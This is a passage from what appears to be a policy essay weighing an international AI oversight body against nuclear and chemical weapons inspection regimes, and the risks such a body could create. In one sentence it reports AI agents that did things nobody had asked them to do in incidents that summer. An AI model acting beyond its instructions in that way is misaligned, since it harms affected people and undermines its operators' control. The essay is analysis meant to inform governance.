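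Earlier research was less favourable. Of 13 quantitative studies that CSIS cites, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion. CSIS warns that it may be impossible to isolate the treaty's effect with statistics.

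Even if the effect is real, inspections may explain only part of it. The United States promised to defend many countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and it threatened to withdraw support from allies such as South Korea and Taiwan when they tried to build them. Gibbons thinks the treaty's greatest success may be the strong norm it created against acquiring these weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison cannot separate the effects of inspections, alliances and that norm.

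The number of countries that join an AI body will be a poor measure of its success, since most could not train a frontier model. A better sign would be a country with many chips changing its plans after joining, although outsiders might never learn what those plans had been. Refusals could also be informative, since other governments would have reason to ask why a country rejects inspections that its neighbours accept.

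### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear technology and AI are too different to be overseen by the same kind of body. Nuclear weapons need plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar materials, which are hard to make and leave measurable traces. AI is mostly software, has many ordinary uses and is difficult or impossible to contain, especially once a model's weights are public.

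The paper also describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq. That is too generous, given what inspectors missed in Libya and Syria. The paper's point about materials is stronger and is supported by the plutonium samples from North Korea.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that an agreement can control hardware instead of software. Its models are the nuclear and chemical regimes and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls.

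Chips are scarce enough to make a large secret training run difficult, much as the shortage of enriched uranium slows a bomb programme. But that scarcity does not help an oversight body control a model once it has been trained. A developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive at home, so they cannot confirm that it is gone, as inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can when they watch someone destroy a shell.

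The chemical convention offers a partial answer to the objection that AI has too many uses. Many dangerous chemicals also have legitimate uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention allows such chemicals for peaceful purposes, bans them as weapons, and requires countries to declare the most worrying ones and accept inspections. An AI agreement could permit most models and examine only those with any of a few dangerous capabilities. This would be harder, because a chemical's properties stay the same, while people can add new abilities to a model after inspectors have tested it.

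Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran most nuclear weapons programmes, so the OPCW is again the better comparison. It has inspected commercial chemical plants thousands of times, under rules that let companies cover equipment or withhold information unrelated to the inspection. American chemical companies supported the convention, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI companies might accept inspections for similar reasons, but their trade secrets are closer to what inspectors would need to examine.

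For AI, Afina and Lewis would prefer a scientific panel like the one for climate change and regulation like that for drugs, with staged releases and audits. These approaches suit the hosted systems that people already misuse, but they would do little about a government that develops a weapon in secret and never releases a product.

Some nuclear methods could also work without an inspectorate. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses. She considers a database of public information highly feasible for AI. The agency's database automatically collects news, scientific papers and company announcements, labels them by country and facility, and updates twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries.

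Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without government permission, much as Epoch AI already does for data centres. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. She considers compulsory lists of each data centre's hardware unlikely in the near future, because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

The speed of AI development may be the hardest problem for a body modelled on the nuclear agency. The agency's board took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol, and many countries took much longer to accept it. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 140 in six years.

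*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limits. The panel would run a broad set of tests on models and lower the compute threshold whenever developers reached the same performance with less compute. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without going through the full legislative process.

A panel can change a number quickly, but it cannot give inspectors a right of entry that governments have not granted. Nuclear inspectors gained that right only after a war exposed what they were missing. Governments that want an AI body to search for undeclared projects would do better to include that power in its founding agreement, even if fewer members join at first.

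## How an oversight body could leave the world less safe

Reducing one danger of an AI oversight body often increases another. Stronger powers would help it find hidden projects, but would also give it more secrets that could leak or be stolen and more ability to coerce people. If the body is weak, governments may rely on it to detect things it cannot, or spend years negotiating over it when they could be passing their own laws.

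### Clean reports that prove little

If inspectors find nothing in a country, other governments may relax, which would give any secret project there more time. This danger comes mainly from weak inspections, because a clean report is poorer evidence of compliance when inspectors are bad at finding violations.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret project, and inspectors would find such a project 30 per cent of the time. After a clean report, the chance that the project exists is still:

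(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7 per cent

A government that now treats the country as cleared is making a mistake, but the inspections would do more harm than good only if governments cut back their own intelligence work a great deal. Suppose intelligence agencies alone would have a 40 per cent chance of finding the project, and inspectors an independent 30 per cent chance. Together they would have a 58 per cent chance. If the agencies then cut back until their own chance was 20 per cent, the combined chance would be 44 per cent, still slightly better than with no inspectors. It would drop below 40 per cent only if the agencies' own chance fell below about 14 per cent.

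Nuclear inspectors have missed several secret programmes, but there is much less evidence that their clean reports made other governments careless. Intelligence agencies still looked for secret programmes in Libya and Syria when both countries were under safeguards, and the United States invaded Iraq despite a clean report. Countries without powerful intelligence agencies would be more likely to rely on the inspectors.

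Test results can mislead people. A developer whose model has passed an international test might spend less on monitoring its users, even though a persistent user could still get past the model's safeguards.

The body could state in each report what it would probably have missed. For example, it might expect to find a site with 10,000 H100s but not one with 1,000. This would keep other governments alert, but it would also show violators how small to keep a site to avoid detection. If only member governments saw these limits, the public would still get a misleading report.

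### Years of negotiation

In September 2026, Finland, Norway and their partners asked UN members to explore an international institution. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected that this would waste time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch. He argued that governments were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce existing European rules and hacking laws, and to make developers liable for harm. He thought the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

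Talks could delay national laws in at least two ways. The officials who would draft a law may be busy negotiating, and a company that dislikes the law can argue that parliament should wait for global rules.

Spielkamp's alternative would work better against some kinds of misuse than others. Liability would give developers a strong reason to improve safeguards on hosted models and act on warnings about customers. Hacking laws might not apply to the developers' executives, because such laws usually require intent, and in the summer's incidents AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Neither liability nor hacking laws would deter a secret military project.

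Governments can also delay for reasons unrelated to global talks. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, criticises the British government for not having answered a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights more than two weeks after the deadline. Britain had not signed the September statement, so its delay is hard to attribute to that initiative.

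Governments can sometimes create international bodies quickly. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former official of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives the example of the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But that agency did not have to search for its members' secret weapons programmes. The article also describes how the OECD's 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after Donald Trump withdrew the United States. A body that includes every country would be even harder to create. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible".

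An agreement could set only minimum rules and let any country pass stricter ones at any time. Parliaments would then have less reason to delay their own laws. However, companies would face different rules in each market, and the prospect of a single set of tests is one of the few things that might persuade American companies to support a global body.

### Where restricted work would go

If an oversight body can enforce strict rules only in its member countries, dangerous work may move elsewhere instead of stopping. Careful developers obey the rules and slow down, while others continue outside the agreement.

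Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If an agreement held back the leading closed developers by six months while open-weight developers outside it kept their pace, the most capable model in the world would soon be one that anyone could download. The outsiders might slow down too, since some of them train on the outputs of closed models, but nobody knows by how much.

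Gomes finds evidence of displacement in the response to American export controls. He cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity smuggled into China, by Epoch's median estimate. The smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but China might have bought far more chips without the controls.

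Large developers would find it hard to move to avoid oversight, because they would need a country with enough electricity and tens of thousands of chips, and governments that export chips could refuse to supply it. Users can switch providers much more easily. For example, the reseller that Anthropic banned was already sending refused prompts to a more permissive competitor.

Rival governments might not take over the restricted work if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that one country's restraint makes others less likely to race.

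Gomes expects less displacement if governments offer a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A university that can get what it needs there has little reason to buy from smugglers. But he accepts that people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere, and they matter most for misuse. Someone would also have to pay the subsidy, and countries that relied on the service would depend on whoever ran it.

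### Who writes the rules

Most people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that the body would oversee. Those companies could also offer the body money and computing power, which could help them shape the rules to protect their position. For example, a mandatory $5 million audit would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million one. Companies might also try to keep inspectors from finding misuse by their own executives.

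Some warning signs appeared in 2026. The White House accord lets companies agree on safety standards among themselves, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Trump setzt bei KI-Unternehmen auf unverbindliche Selbstregulation* (2026). In July the UN launched a commission on the benefits of AI. Stokel-Walker reports that its more than 40 members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. At the Security Council's meeting on AI in September, the researcher Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker who came from neither industry nor government, according to IPS Journal.

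None of this proves capture, because the UN commission has no regulatory powers and governments have good reason to ask developers about their models. A company's interests may also match the public's, as when a developer with expensive safeguards benefits from a rule that makes its rivals adopt them too.

Donations could give companies more lasting influence. McNeil (2026) warns in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that a global AI fund could make countries more dependent on the dominant companies if the fund relied on their computing power, models and training. A government that ran public services on donated models might hesitate to vote to inspect the company that donated them.

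A few states could shape the rules as well. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) note in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that the institutions now shaping AI governance are concentrated in a few wealthy countries, companies and research centres. They want other countries to have trained regulators, auditors and judges, because a government that cannot evaluate a model has to accept someone else's judgment.

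The body could avoid some of this influence by taking money only from member governments and by barring inspectors from joining a company they had recently inspected. It would then have less computing power for its tests and more trouble hiring people who understand the newest systems. Giving smaller countries more votes would also help, but the countries with the most to inspect might leave.

### What inspectors and tests give away

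The risk of leaks grows with the body's access. A panel that reads published research has few secrets to leak, but inspectors who test unreleased models may learn how to misuse them. Checks that reveal only whether a developer has passed can protect most trade secrets, but a warning about a dangerous capability can't be limited in this way because it has to include some detail to be useful.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless Szilard explains the danger, but explaining it spreads the idea. An oversight body would face the same choice if its testers found that a model could help someone design a pathogen.

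The more governments an oversight body shares a secret report with, the more likely the report is to leak. If each government independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five governments and 33 per cent with 40.

International bodies also spread knowledge on purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries technical help with peaceful nuclear work. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use.

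This does not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, because a government that already wanted a bomb had reason to ask for such help. In 2011 Hymans argued that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper developing countries' ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that other forces offset much of the danger, largely because governments that feared proliferation intervened. Technical help may therefore be much safer when other countries watch how the recipient uses it.

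The study is also an imperfect parallel for AI inspections because it is about assistance. It is more relevant to China's new AI organisation and the proposed UN fund, which would help countries obtain AI technology. Even in those cases, assistance may add less danger than it does with nuclear technology, because countries can already download capable models without help.

One precaution would be to have one organisation provide assistance and another carry out inspections. Roberts finds that the nuclear agency's duties to promote nuclear power, prevent its military use and improve safety sometimes conflict, which slows the adoption of better inspection tools. But many poorer countries want technology more than inspections, so an organisation that offered only inspections might have fewer members.

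Stricter secrecy would also reduce leaks, but it would make the body less accountable to the public. If only a few officials could see the test results, outside scientists could not tell whether a test was fair or whether the body had hidden a bad result to please a powerful member. The body could publish its verdicts and general methods while withholding the dangerous details. Outsiders could then criticise the methods but would still have to trust the results.

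### Slower defences

Limits on AI development also hinder people who would use better models to repair software or design vaccines. Stricter limits hinder them more, as does better enforcement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe a version of this argument when they set out the case for it. Supporters of racing say that advanced AI could cure diseases, so people would die if it were delayed. They also say that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants. The second point is about keeping AI under human control, but defenders against misuse have a similar need, since a better model may find a security flaw that an older one misses.

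Slower progress would hold back attackers too, as long as they depended on the same models, and it might even favour defenders for a while. Companies often take months to install a security fix that already exists, and a vaccine needs trials and factories however quickly AI designs it. A pause in new models would give defenders time to catch up with the dangers of existing ones.

The argument is much more convincing if attackers ignore the limits. A state that secretly trained a better model than anyone else's could use it to attack software that nobody else had been able to test with a model that good.

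An agreement could let vetted defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, work with models that nobody else may use. But each exemption would give more people the chance to misuse the model, and a government could describe an offensive project as defensive. Limiting only the training of new models would harm defenders less than limiting the use of models, because they could keep working with the models they already had.

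### A body that can find everyone

A body able to find every secret AI project would need to know a great deal about what people do with computers. Whoever controlled the body could use that knowledge to persecute opponents.

Bostrom nevertheless gives a reason the world might need very strong powers of this kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains one, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

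His vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He describes three features of the present world that make it vulnerable:

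- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that the last group includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people today. If any of them could destroy a city with household materials, threats of punishment would not be enough, and nobody could remove all the materials. Governments would have to detect each attacker's preparations in time to intervene. One country that refused to watch its citizens, even to protect their privacy, could endanger everyone else. Bostrom therefore concludes that some technologies would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

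Nick Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around their neck. AI would analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer. He estimates that this would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person each year.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despotic governments from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also notes that stronger control within countries has historically made wars between them bloodier, so surveillance alone might increase some risks. He does not claim that the system's benefits would outweigh its dangers.

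The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The estimate of one person in a million is also a guess. Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people exist, but there are few known examples. This may be because hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale, or because those who do usually lack the means. If AI provided the means, only the first explanation would be reassuring.

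Mistaken accusations would be a serious problem even if the guess were right. Suppose a system watched 8 billion people, caught all 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after attacks had destroyed a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require a false alarm rate of no more than 0.01 per cent. Mass arrests could also turn more people against the government, and perhaps lead some of them to plan attacks.

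The proposed AI bodies would be far less intrusive because they would mostly count chips and inspect large data centres. But if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, achieving the same goal will require searching smaller and more private places, perhaps even home computers. A body might also want records of electricity use, payments and researchers' jobs to find small projects, and a government could use those records to track dissidents.

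If an oversight body had its own AI laboratory, or could turn off other people's chips, its leaders could also commit the misuse they were supposed to prevent, and there might be no one strong enough to stop them.

Narrower powers would reduce these dangers. Bostrom mentions targeted measures that give partial protection, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. An AI agreement could limit inspectors to hardware above a certain size, forbid other uses of their data, require several countries to approve any shutdown, and make the body's powers expire unless members renewed them. But inspectors would then have to leave small groups to national police, even when they had good reason to suspect them. Requiring several approvals would slow an emergency shutdown, and each renewal would give a powerful member a chance to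 end the inspections.
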